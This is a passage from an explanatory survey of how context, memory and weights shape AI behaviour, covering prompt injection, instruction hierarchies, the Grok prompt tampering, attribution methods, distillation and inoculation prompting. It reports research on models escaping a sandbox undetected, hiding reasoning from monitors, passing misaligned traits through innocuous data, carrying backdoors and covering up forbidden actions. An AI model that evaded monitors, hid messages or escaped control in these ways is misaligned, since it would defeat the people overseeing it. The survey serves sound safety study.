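Saved memory lets context persist across sessions, somewhat as weights do. An entry that the software loads in every session can affect every response until someone deletes it. An entry that the software has to search for can affect a response only when the search finds it. Unlike a trained change, a memory entry usually affects one user or one agent, and people can read it if it is stored as text. But the model often writes the entries itself, so a mistake in one session can influence later ones without anyone having approved the entry.

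### Herd's argument that memory changes alignment

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Developers mostly test the results before release, when the model has few or no memories. Herd argues that this testing won't be enough for agents that learn while people use them.

Herd argues that companies have a strong incentive to give agents memory, because a worker who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most office jobs. Methods for doing this already exist, including summaries, retrieval and fine-tuning. Most of what an agent learns will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in. But a new belief can change how an agent applies its values even if the values stay the same. If an agent trained to be helpful and honest to people concludes that AI systems are people too, and saves this conclusion, it may behave very differently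 from then on. Herd thinks it would be hard to block such beliefs while allowing the useful ones.

In 2025 Herd had mostly anecdotes to support this, such as ChatGPT sessions in which the model claimed to be self-aware. Later experiments confirm part of the argument. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), saved experience changed how often agents carried out harmful requests, even though their weights stayed fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent that behaved safely for many rounds, then suddenly became unsafe at round 60. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe outcomes became substantially less frequent when the researchers removed the memory, though they had built that memory to resemble one that had already gone wrong. These experiments show that memory can make agents less safe, but they don't show that agents develop lasting new goals.

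The main reply is that people can inspect and undo saved memory. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives a further reason for Herd's concern. A model that happens to favour gaining long-term influence in one session has a motive to save notes that lead later sessions to do the same. But the model was not badly misaligned at the start, so developers can almost always return it to its starting state. They can also delete memories regularly, keep several separate memory stores, or use a copy of the model without memory to check the agent's actions.

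Each of these measures has drawbacks. Deleting memories also removes useful ones, and a copy without memory may not know enough to recognise a bad action. Plain text is easier to audit than lists of numbers, but it may be less effective as memory, and a model could hide a message in ordinary-looking text. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative for now. The reply is strongest for memories like ChatGPT's list of facts, which is short and readable. It is weaker for an agent with thousands of entries that nobody has time to read, and it doesn't apply to memories that a developer trains into the weights.

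### Many writers, one sequence

When a customer asks a shop's AI assistant about a kettle, the context may contain text from the model's developer, the shop, the customer, an order-tracking tool and web pages written by strangers. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but the basic design doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the shop's instructions and ignore those in a web page.

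People can exploit this by putting instructions in text they expect a model to read, such as a web page or an email. This is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the model or the shop's computers, only the ability to write something the assistant will load. If the assistant saves the instruction in its memory, the instruction can also affect later sessions.

### Ranking the sources

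One defence is an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which one the model should follow when they conflict. The levels in OpenAI's Model Spec are an example. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, which concerns only whether a model carries out an instruction.

Training can teach a model to treat text from a lower-ranked source as material to work on. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes examples in which the model treats the lower-ranked instruction as input to the higher-ranked one. For example, if the operator tells the model to translate every message into French and a user writes "Tell me a joke", the model should reply with the French for "Tell me a joke". A program can check such answers, so developers can easily produce many examples.

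Models still differ widely in how well they respect the ranking. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, wrote 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources gave incompatible instructions. When a policy in the system message conflicted with later text, every Qwen model they tested followed the later text in most cases, while gpt-oss mostly followed the policy, at least when it acted. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, all the models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it came first in a labelled user message. An operator therefore can't assume that the system message is the strongest place for a rule, even though it is the safest from compaction.

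The ranking also weakens over a conversation. *IHDec* (2026) found the largest drop when users contradicted the system prompt twice. The model's earlier replies had followed the user's format, which gave it a pattern to continue.

Agents add a further difficulty because they take instructions from many sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the Model Spec has five fixed levels, whereas a coding agent may receive instructions from system prompts, tool descriptions and other agents, each trusted to a different degree. It proposes stating each source's rank in the prompt, so that operators can add levels without retraining the model.

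### Separating instructions from data

Another defence changes the network so that it processes instructions and data differently. A model normally turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "cancel" starts with the same embedding in a system prompt as in a web page. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees. If an embedding had only two numbers, this would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The rotation keeps the embedding's length but changes its direction, which marks the token as data from the first layer onward.

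In tests on several families of open models, ASIDE separated instructions from data much better than an ordinary design, with no loss of usefulness. It also reduced the success of prompt injection without any special safety training. But the tests covered only single exchanges, where it is clear which text is data. In a conversation, a customer's message often contains both. For example, "My order says 30 days, so please refund me" contains a claim the assistant should check and a request it should act on. The method also doesn't detect whether a document is true, and the software has to label each piece of text correctly before the model receives it.

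### Harmless documents can make a model less safe

Even documents that contain no instructions can change which requests a model refuses. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, each once on its own and once with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved very differently with the paragraphs, and mostly gave many more unsafe answers. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

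Unsafe documents explain only a small part of this. In cases where all five paragraphs were safe, Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. In some of these answers, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. In others, it added harmful details from its weights, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents.

An and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to refuse a direct question, but not a request to summarise sources on the same subject. Even a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and more paragraphs made unsafe answers more likely. The effect was not universal, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers only 0.7% of the time with safe documents. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but an operator should still test refusals with retrieved documents in the context.

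### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

People inside a company can misuse write access too. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI called the change unauthorised and did not name the person responsible. The company already required a review of changes to the prompt, but someone had got around it, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes. It had also happened before. In February, an employee had changed the prompt without approval, and Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*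 (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and it began to publish the prompts.

Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had used the same kind of access to make GPT-4o less sycophantic overnight. The speed that helps in an emergency also lets one person do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Producing the same behaviour through training would have required data, computing power and a new release, and would have given colleagues more chances to stop it.

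Requiring a second person to approve each edit reduces this risk but slows down urgent corrections. A company could skip approval for edits that only restore an earlier approved prompt, and require it for any new text.

### Undoing a bad entry and undoing bad training

Suppose a customer persuades the shop's assistant to save a note that the refund period is 60 days. Once staff find the note, they can delete it in seconds without changing anything else the assistant does. But the assistant may have repeated "60 days" in open conversations, a summary may include it, and later notes may build on it. As with facts in a database, staff have to find every copy. If they can't, they can restore the whole memory from a backup made before the note was saved, as long as they have one and know when the problem began.

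If training taught the assistant the wrong period instead, staff can't search for copies. They have to either restore the old weights, which loses the rest of that training run, or train on corrections, which may only hide the error.

In both cases the assistant may already have acted by the time someone corrects the context. Deleting the note doesn't recover refunds the shop has paid, and restoring an instruction to ask first doesn't bring back deleted emails. For actions that are hard to reverse, a confirmation step outside the model is safer than a quick correction.

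A bad entry can also end up in the model's weights through later training. Redwood Research mentions that a developer might train a model every few days on recent conversations so that it remembers them without having them in its context. If some of those conversations contain the 60-day note, the model may learn the wrong period, and deleting the note will no longer be enough to correct it. So the shop should check its saved chats for known errors before it fine-tunes on them.

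## What inspection of prompts, stores and weights can reveal

When the shop's assistant tells a customer the wrong refund period, staff can check a log to see what text the model received. To find out which part of that text affected the answer, they need to run experiments. Why it had that effect may depend on computation that never appears as text, and current tools can read only some of that computation.

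### Logs and published prompts

The software around a model can save the complete context of every response. Staff can then search the context of a faulty answer for a phrase such as "30 days" and compare it with the context of a correct answer. They should save the text of retrieved passages as well as the titles, because someone may edit a page after the assistant has used it. When an answer comes from the trained weights, a developer who has kept all the training data may still be unable to look up which documents led to it.

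Some companies also let outsiders read their prompts. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, with dates, so readers can compare versions. xAI followed in May 2025, after the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. But a published prompt is only part of the context. Anthropic's prompts do not apply to products that other developers build on Claude, and Willison pointed out in 2025 that they left out the instructions for tools such as web search.

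Reading a prompt also doesn't show which line caused a problem. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X after an update reactivated old instructions. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means it removed parts of the input and compared the results. One of the responsible lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

### Removing passages to see which ones matter

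*ContextCite* (2024) turns this kind of test into a general method:

1. The model answers with its full context, which the software divides into sources, such as sentences or passages.
2. The software removes a random selection of sources and calculates how probable the same answer would be without them. It repeats this with other selections.
3. It fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from the sources present.

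The formula works with log-odds, s = log [p / (1 − p)], because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 but log-odds can take any value:

s ≈ b + e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + … + eₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is missing, eᵢ is the estimated effect of that source, and b is the estimate for an empty context.

Suppose the shop's assistant correctly answers "14 days" with three passages in its context. The returns policy and the FAQ both give 14 days, while last year's newsletter gives 30. Because there are only three passages, the software can try all eight combinations. The numbers are invented, but the first two rows match the kettle example.

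| Passages present | Log-odds of "14" | Probability of "14" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 12% |
| Policy | 4 | 98% |
| FAQ | 3 | 95% |
| Policy and FAQ | 5 | 99% |
| Newsletter | −4 | 2% |
| Policy and newsletter | 2 | 88% |
| FAQ and newsletter | 1 | 73% |
| All three | 3 | 95% |

In the best-fitting formula, the policy has an effect of 4, the FAQ 3 and the newsletter −2, with b = −1. The policy's effect is an average, because adding the policy raises the log-odds by 6 when the FAQ is missing but by only 2 when the FAQ is present and already contains the number stated in the policy. Staff can see from the newsletter's negative effect that it makes the right answer less likely, even though the answer was right this time.

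A simpler test, called leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time from the full context. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents faster ways to estimate its results. In the example, leave-one-out gives the policy an effect of only 2 and the FAQ an effect of 1, because each can substitute for the other. Random removal reduces this problem, but the formula still assumes that the passages' effects can be added together. With all three passages, it predicts log-odds of 4, but the true value is 3.

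A real context has too many combinations of sentences to try them all. In one example, *ContextCite* used 32 random removals for a context of 98 sentences. So few can be enough because the fitting procedure sets most effects to zero, and a handful of sentences often explains a statement well. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces the computation further by using such removals to learn to predict a source's effect from the model's attention to it.

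Both methods need the model's probabilities. A company whose provider returns only text can still remove a passage, ask the question 50 times and count how often each answer appears.

### Correct citations for answers from memory

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, and correctly cites the kettle's manual. The model also learned this fact in training, so it might have written the sentence without using the manual and then looked for a page to cite. If staff later corrected a mistake in the manual, the assistant's answer might not change.

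*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) distinguishes whether a source supports a statement from whether the model relied on that source. It found that up to 57% of citations failed the test of reliance, a failure readers can't detect by checking the cited page.

Removing the manual is a better check, but it can also mislead. If either the manual or the model's memory is enough to produce the answer, removing the manual won't change the answer, even if the model did use it. Staff can instead change a detail in a test copy and see whether the answer changes to match. This shows whether the page can control the answer, which is what the shop needs to know.

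Another approach looks for the two sources inside the model. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, which found separate directions for memory and context in the hidden state, used them to follow models' explanations token by token. With h for the hidden state, uₘ for the memory direction and u꜀ for the context direction, the share of memory is

|uₘ·h| / (|uₘ·h| + |u꜀·h|)

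The researchers applied this to answers from Llama 3.1 8B in which people had marked the passages that the supplied documents did not support. The share of memory averaged 54% in answers with such passages and 51% in the others. When the researchers set both directions to the levels typical of supported answers, a larger model judged 193 of 450 responses to be hallucinated, down from 243. Reducing only the memory part lowered the number to 202, and raising only the context part lowered it to 221.

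Relying on memory is probably one cause of unsupported statements, but a 3-point difference between averages is too small to show whether a particular sentence came from memory. An earlier method that adjusted other parts of the network reduced hallucinations more, and the researchers accept that their memory direction is not the whole cause.

### The case for agents that think in text

Some agents store their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language, as well as documents. In 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that this makes such agents easier to understand and direct. The agents they describe call a language model repeatedly and save its output. Each agent writes down what it observes, draws conclusions, makes a plan for its goal and revises the plan when something changes.

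Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three problems in aligning AI:

- **Specifying the goal.** A designer who trains an agent with a numerical reward may reward the wrong thing. A language agent can receive its goal as a sentence, and the model already has a good grasp of what such sentences normally mean.
- **Learning the wrong goal.** An agent trained on a game in which the coin is always on the right may learn to run right rather than to collect coins. A written goal can name the coin.
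- **Understanding the agent.** People can read the agent's beliefs and plans and predict its actions from them, as they do with other people.

By the same argument, people can correct an agent by editing its notes. If the shop's purchasing agent has noted that a supplier is unreliable, staff can read the note, see that the agent confused two companies, and change the note.

The argument depends on the text guiding what the agent does. A language model still chooses each action, and training shaped how it interprets the goal. Zhu and Yuan's experiments show that a model's actions can differ from the text, since models that broke a rule could usually still state it. The saved plan may also leave out reasoning the model did not write down.

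### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Until recently, models could do little difficult reasoning without writing it out. The network runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Writing an intermediate result adds it to the context, where later steps can use it. This written reasoning is called the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading it offers a chance to catch an intention to misbehave, but warns that the method is imperfect and might not last.

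By December 2026, models could do much more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well monitors can catch a model's misbehaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

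In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

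AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to models' actions as they tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

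The trend does not seem to depend on anyone trying to hide reasoning. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that the company did not intend this. OpenAI's research suggests that ordinary improvements are the cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing as they get better at predicting text in pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write.

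These results weaken Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim about understanding an agent more than their claim about directing it. Staff can still rewrite a goal and test the effect, but a short written plan no longer shows that the agent did little other thinking. Long projects are easier to follow, because an agent with fixed weights has to save whatever it needs for the next session, and if it saves text, people can read it. AISI likewise considers monitoring still useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

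### Prompts made of numbers

Context doesn't have to be readable. The network turns every token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so a designer with access to the weights can use a soft prompt, which consists of such lists inserted directly in place of words.

To make a soft prompt, the designer starts with arbitrary numbers and places them before each training example. Training then adjusts these numbers to make the right answers more probable, without changing the model's weights. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) found in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that this worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model on the largest version of T5, which has 11 billion weights. A five-token soft prompt contained only 20,480 numbers.

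The vectors in a soft prompt rarely match the embedding of any real word. Interpreting them by looking up the nearest word to each is unreliable, as Khashabi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained soft prompts that performed one task while the nearest words described a different or even opposite task. These prompts scored within about 2% of the best soft prompts of the same length.

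If the shop used a soft prompt for its refund rule, staff could remove it in a second, which would end its effect. But they couldn't read it, usefully compare two versions or change 30 days to 14 by hand. They would have to train a new one and test it, as they would with weights. A system prompt is legible because it is written in words, so a designer who replaces it with a soft prompt loses that legibility without changing the model.

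### Readable data with hidden effects

Training data can consist entirely of readable text and still have effects that no reader would expect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A program discarded every response that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

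The method also passed on harmful traits. When the teacher was a model misaligned by training on insecure code, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. The rate was below 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

When the researchers put the number lists in a model's context instead of training on them, the model did not acquire the trait. Models prompted to examine the data couldn't reliably identify the trait either. The trait also generally did not transfer between different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that just any model could read.

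A simplified calculation shows how training on unrelated data can transfer a trait. Let D be the small change in weights that gives a teacher its trait, and let the table J show how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JD. A student that starts from the same weights and takes a small training step to imitate those outputs changes its weights in the direction JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step leads towards the teacher's change, multiply the two:

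D · (JᵀJD) = |JD|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step can't lead away from D, whatever the data are about. The calculation doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights, and it covers only one small step, while the experiments used many.

Reading another assistant's chats is therefore not a complete check before the shop fine-tunes a model on them. Staff should also find out which model wrote the chats and how it behaves, especially if it is closely related to the one they are training. Using the same chats as context avoids this effect, but the model may still copy visible faults.

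### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers who want to know why a model gave an answer can look at its activations, such as the hidden state, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. For years, interpretability research aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how these work together. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from that goal. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later.

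Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's output reveals less than it used to, because Claude Mythos 5.2 solves many more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models did. The team also has to investigate real incidents, such as models trying to cover up forbidden actions, where it matters what the model was computing when it acted.

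One of the newer tools translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

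During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested even when it didn't write this. In another experiment, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But training rewards only the reconstruction, so a description may not be true as a person would read it. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

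A different tool lists the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. If someone asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the tool might show "France" before the model answers "Paris". In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version that finds such intermediate results more reliably. This version could recover some of the reasoning that models no longer write down.

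Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Fully explaining how a model works has also proved difficult.

Tools that read activations also show only what the model computes on the inputs someone tries. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes, for example, gave misaligned answers when the subject was fishing. An auditor who never mentioned fishing might find nothing unusual in its activations.

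## Moving behaviour from context into weights, and using context to limit what training teaches

Staff can read a system prompt and change it in a minute, yet developers sometimes train its effect into the weights and then delete the text. One reason is to avoid processing the same text with every message. If the shop's prompt has 3,000 tokens and customers send 10,000 messages a day, the model processes 30 million prompt tokens daily. A long prompt also slows down each answer and takes up memory. Deleting the prompt also helps keep its rules secret. Customers may persuade an assistant to repeat its prompt, but without one they would have to work out the rules from its answers. Weights also persist from one session to the next.

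### Context distillation

In 2021, Askell and colleagues described context distillation, a way to move behaviour from context into weights. It uses two copies of a model. The teacher copy receives a text, such as a system prompt, and the student copy doesn't. Training changes the student's weights until it answers as the teacher does. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains safety policies into reasoning models, has a similar aim.

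In the early form, the teacher writes answers with the text in its context, and the student learns to predict those answers without that text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, point out that this student only practises continuing the teacher's writing, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. In their version, the student writes the answers and learns to match the teacher's prediction at each token. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained.

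Both forms need a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, then averages these logarithms, giving each token the weight of its probability in the first set of predictions:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) × log [P(y) / Q(y)], summed over all tokens y

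The result is 0 when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. In the kettle example, the model gives "30" a probability of 88% without the returns policy and 2% with it, so KL(student || teacher) starts at about 3. It falls to 1.3 when the student gives "30" a probability of 50%, and to 0 when the student matches the teacher.

The early form of context distillation puts the teacher first in the KL divergence. This penalises the student most for missing something the teacher might write, so a small student may spread its probability over too many answers. Ye and colleagues put the student first, which penalises it most for writing something the teacher would not, so it concentrates on the teacher's most likely answers.

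One training step for a system prompt works like this:

1. The software picks 128 questions, and the student answers each one without the prompt.
2. The teacher receives the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes its own predictions at every token of that answer.
3. The software calculates the divergence at each of the n tokens and takes the average: L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ KL(student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) || teacher(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).
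4. Training adjusts the student's weights to make L smaller. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

If the student writes "You have 30", the teacher's predictions strongly favour "14" in place of "30", so the training step makes the student more likely to write "14" and less likely to write "30".

Ye and colleagues ran 50 such steps with a system prompt for medical multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of right answers.

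| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Early distillation, no prompt | On-policy distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The distilled models outperformed the prompted model, probably because they were also trained on questions that the prompted model never received. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the weights hold everything in the prompt. On-policy distillation also did less damage to performance on other tasks. When Qwen 2.5 3B learned a prompt for spotting harmful content, it scored about 4 points higher on the medical questions after on-policy distillation than after early distillation.

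The score on Sokoban, a game about pushing a box to a target, was 53.9% when the teacher's weights stayed fixed, but 18.8% when they changed along with the student's.

### Distilling an agent's own notes

The same method can move an agent's saved experience into its weights. Ye and colleagues had a model attempt a series of problems and write down general lessons after each one, without seeing the right answers. They then distilled the notes. Without notes, Qwen3-1.7B won 6.3% of games of Frozen Lake, in which the player must cross a small grid without falling into a hole. It won 31.4% with the best set of notes in its context and 38.3% after on-policy distillation. The test had only 128 games, and they chose the version of the distilled model that scored best on it, which somewhat favours distillation.

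Writing lessons from earlier attempts was necessary because putting the raw records of those attempts in the context lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics from 75.1% to 70.5%, while the lessons raised it to 77.4%. Giving smaller models the lessons Qwen3-8B wrote as text could make them worse, but distillation from Qwen3-8B with the same lessons improved them.

The notes can also be wrong. One published example from Frozen Lake describes the squares marked H as walls, when they are holes. That mistake does little harm, since the player should avoid both. But after distillation, nobody can correct such an error by editing a line of the notes.

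### When the original text comes back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that giving a distilled model the text it learned from often makes the model worse, though it ought to change nothing. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, covering system prompts, games and mathematics. In 8 of them, returning the text lowered accuracy and turned many right answers into wrong ones. In the others, the text still helped or made little difference.

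"Harm" is the share of right answers that become wrong when the text returns. The highest harm with a system prompt was 15.7%, for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions. Some games had higher rates, but there the models chose their moves partly at random, so some of the reversals would have happened without the text.

This happens because the training objective compares the teacher only with the student that has no text. It doesn't constrain what the student does when the text is present, so weight changes that improve the student's behaviour without the text can worsen its behaviour with it.

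Wang and colleagues added a second term, which they call No-Context Anchoring:

L = (distillation loss) + b × KL(student without c || student with c)

The weight b was usually 0.5. Training treats the student's prediction without the text as a fixed target, so this term only moves the prediction made with the text. The term also limits how much damage the text can do, because the average change in the probability of a right answer can't exceed the square root of half the average divergence. If the divergence over whole answers averages 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points.

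The extra term reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. The table shows four of the combinations. An arrow marks a smaller student learning from a larger teacher.

| Model and task | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with it | Harm | Accuracy with it, after anchoring | Harm after anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% | 75.3% | 1.6% |
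| Qwen3 4B, Frozen Lake | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3 4B → 1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0% | 32.8% | 35.7% | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 4B → 1.7B, Frozen Lake | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% | 70.1% | 13.3% |

In the last row, the student had not yet absorbed everything useful in the text. Anchoring taught it to behave as if the text were absent, so the text no longer helped it. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

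The shop could run into this problem by accident if it distils its returns policy but leaves the policy page in the document collection, because the search will keep putting the page back into the context. Editing the page is a greater worry. Anchoring trains a model to give the same answer with or without the policy, so the model might also give the old answer after the policy changes. These experiments put the original text back into the context, not an edited version, so they don't show whether this would happen.

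### Doc-to-LoRA

Ordinary context distillation needs a new training run for each text. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce the change in weights directly from a document.

The change takes the form of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can attach to a model and remove again. A layer's weights form a large table W. The adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, scaled by a number s:

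new W = W + s × BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A, the adapter needs only 64,000.

To make an adapter, the model reads the document once, and the second network turns the resulting hidden states into B and A for each layer. The model can then answer questions without the document in its context. Charakorn and colleagues trained this 309-million-weight network on about 3.2 million texts. They used the objective from context distillation, so that the model with the adapter would answer as it does with the text in its context.

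For Gemma 2 2B, making an adapter took less than a second. On short reading passages, the adapted model scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in its context. Distilling each passage separately, with 100 practice questions, took more than ten minutes and did worse. Answering from 128,000 tokens of text took over 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the text in context, but less than 50 megabytes with an adapter.

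On long documents, the adapted model reached about 85% of the in-context score on one set of questions but only about half on two others. An adapter can also worsen the model's answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked general questions, the model scored less than half of what it scored with that sentence in its context. They suspect that the second network learned to treat every question as being about the document, since that was always true in its training.

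On the three properties, an adapter falls between supplied text and further training.

| | Text in context | Doc-to-LoRA adapter | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | One response, unless the software sends it again | Until the software detaches it | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Legibility | Readable | Readable document, unreadable adapter | Unreadable weights |
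| Controllability | Edit a line | Edit the document and make a new adapter in under a second; detach it to restore the original model | New training run and new tests |

The adapter offers little benefit for the shop's refund rule, which fits in a few lines and has to be exactly right. It is better suited to a 300-page product manual that customers ask about all day, if staff can tolerate some wrong answers or check the answers against the text.

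### Inoculation prompting

Context distillation removes a text from the student's context so that training has to put the text's effect into the weights. Inoculation prompting instead supplies a text during training so that the weights don't have to absorb a behaviour, and then drops the text.

Developers need to limit what training teaches when their data mixes useful and unwanted content. For example, a shop's old chats may be full of product knowledge but also show staff often promising refunds that the policy forbids. With inoculation prompting, the shop would put "You promise refunds that the policy forbids" before every chat in the training data, then leave that line out when using the finished assistant.

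Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the effect with two harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

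They then tried to prevent narrow fine-tuning from causing emergent misalignment. Training with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in context greatly reduced the misalignment on three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour, which the line didn't describe.

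The prompt had to describe the problem. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt saying the model's code often has a subtle error worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not. The researchers also defended a model against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted in the training data. They didn't need to know the trigger, because a prompt saying that the assistant is evil only when the user's message contains "an unusual token" was enough.

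Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published a paper under the same main title in the same month. They asked whether a model can still learn a useful skill from flawed examples, and tested four cases:

- **Code that cheats.** Every training solution passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With a prompt asking for code that works only on that test, Qwen 2 7B learned to write more correct solutions and cheated less than without it. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than before the training.
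- **A misleading pattern.** In a set of restaurant reviews, those that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. A prompt that stated this pattern recovered most of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B otherwise lost when the pattern was reversed.
- **Agreeing with the user.** Gemma 2B trained on maths conversations in which the user was always right. Prompts telling it to assume so made it less likely to accept wrong answers later.
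- **Toxic replies.** The training data consisted of persuasive but abusive Reddit comments. Four of five prompts asking for such abuse made Qwen 2 7B less abusive than a safety instruction added only when the model was in use.

Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked in the maths test, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective.

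### Explaining a behaviour away

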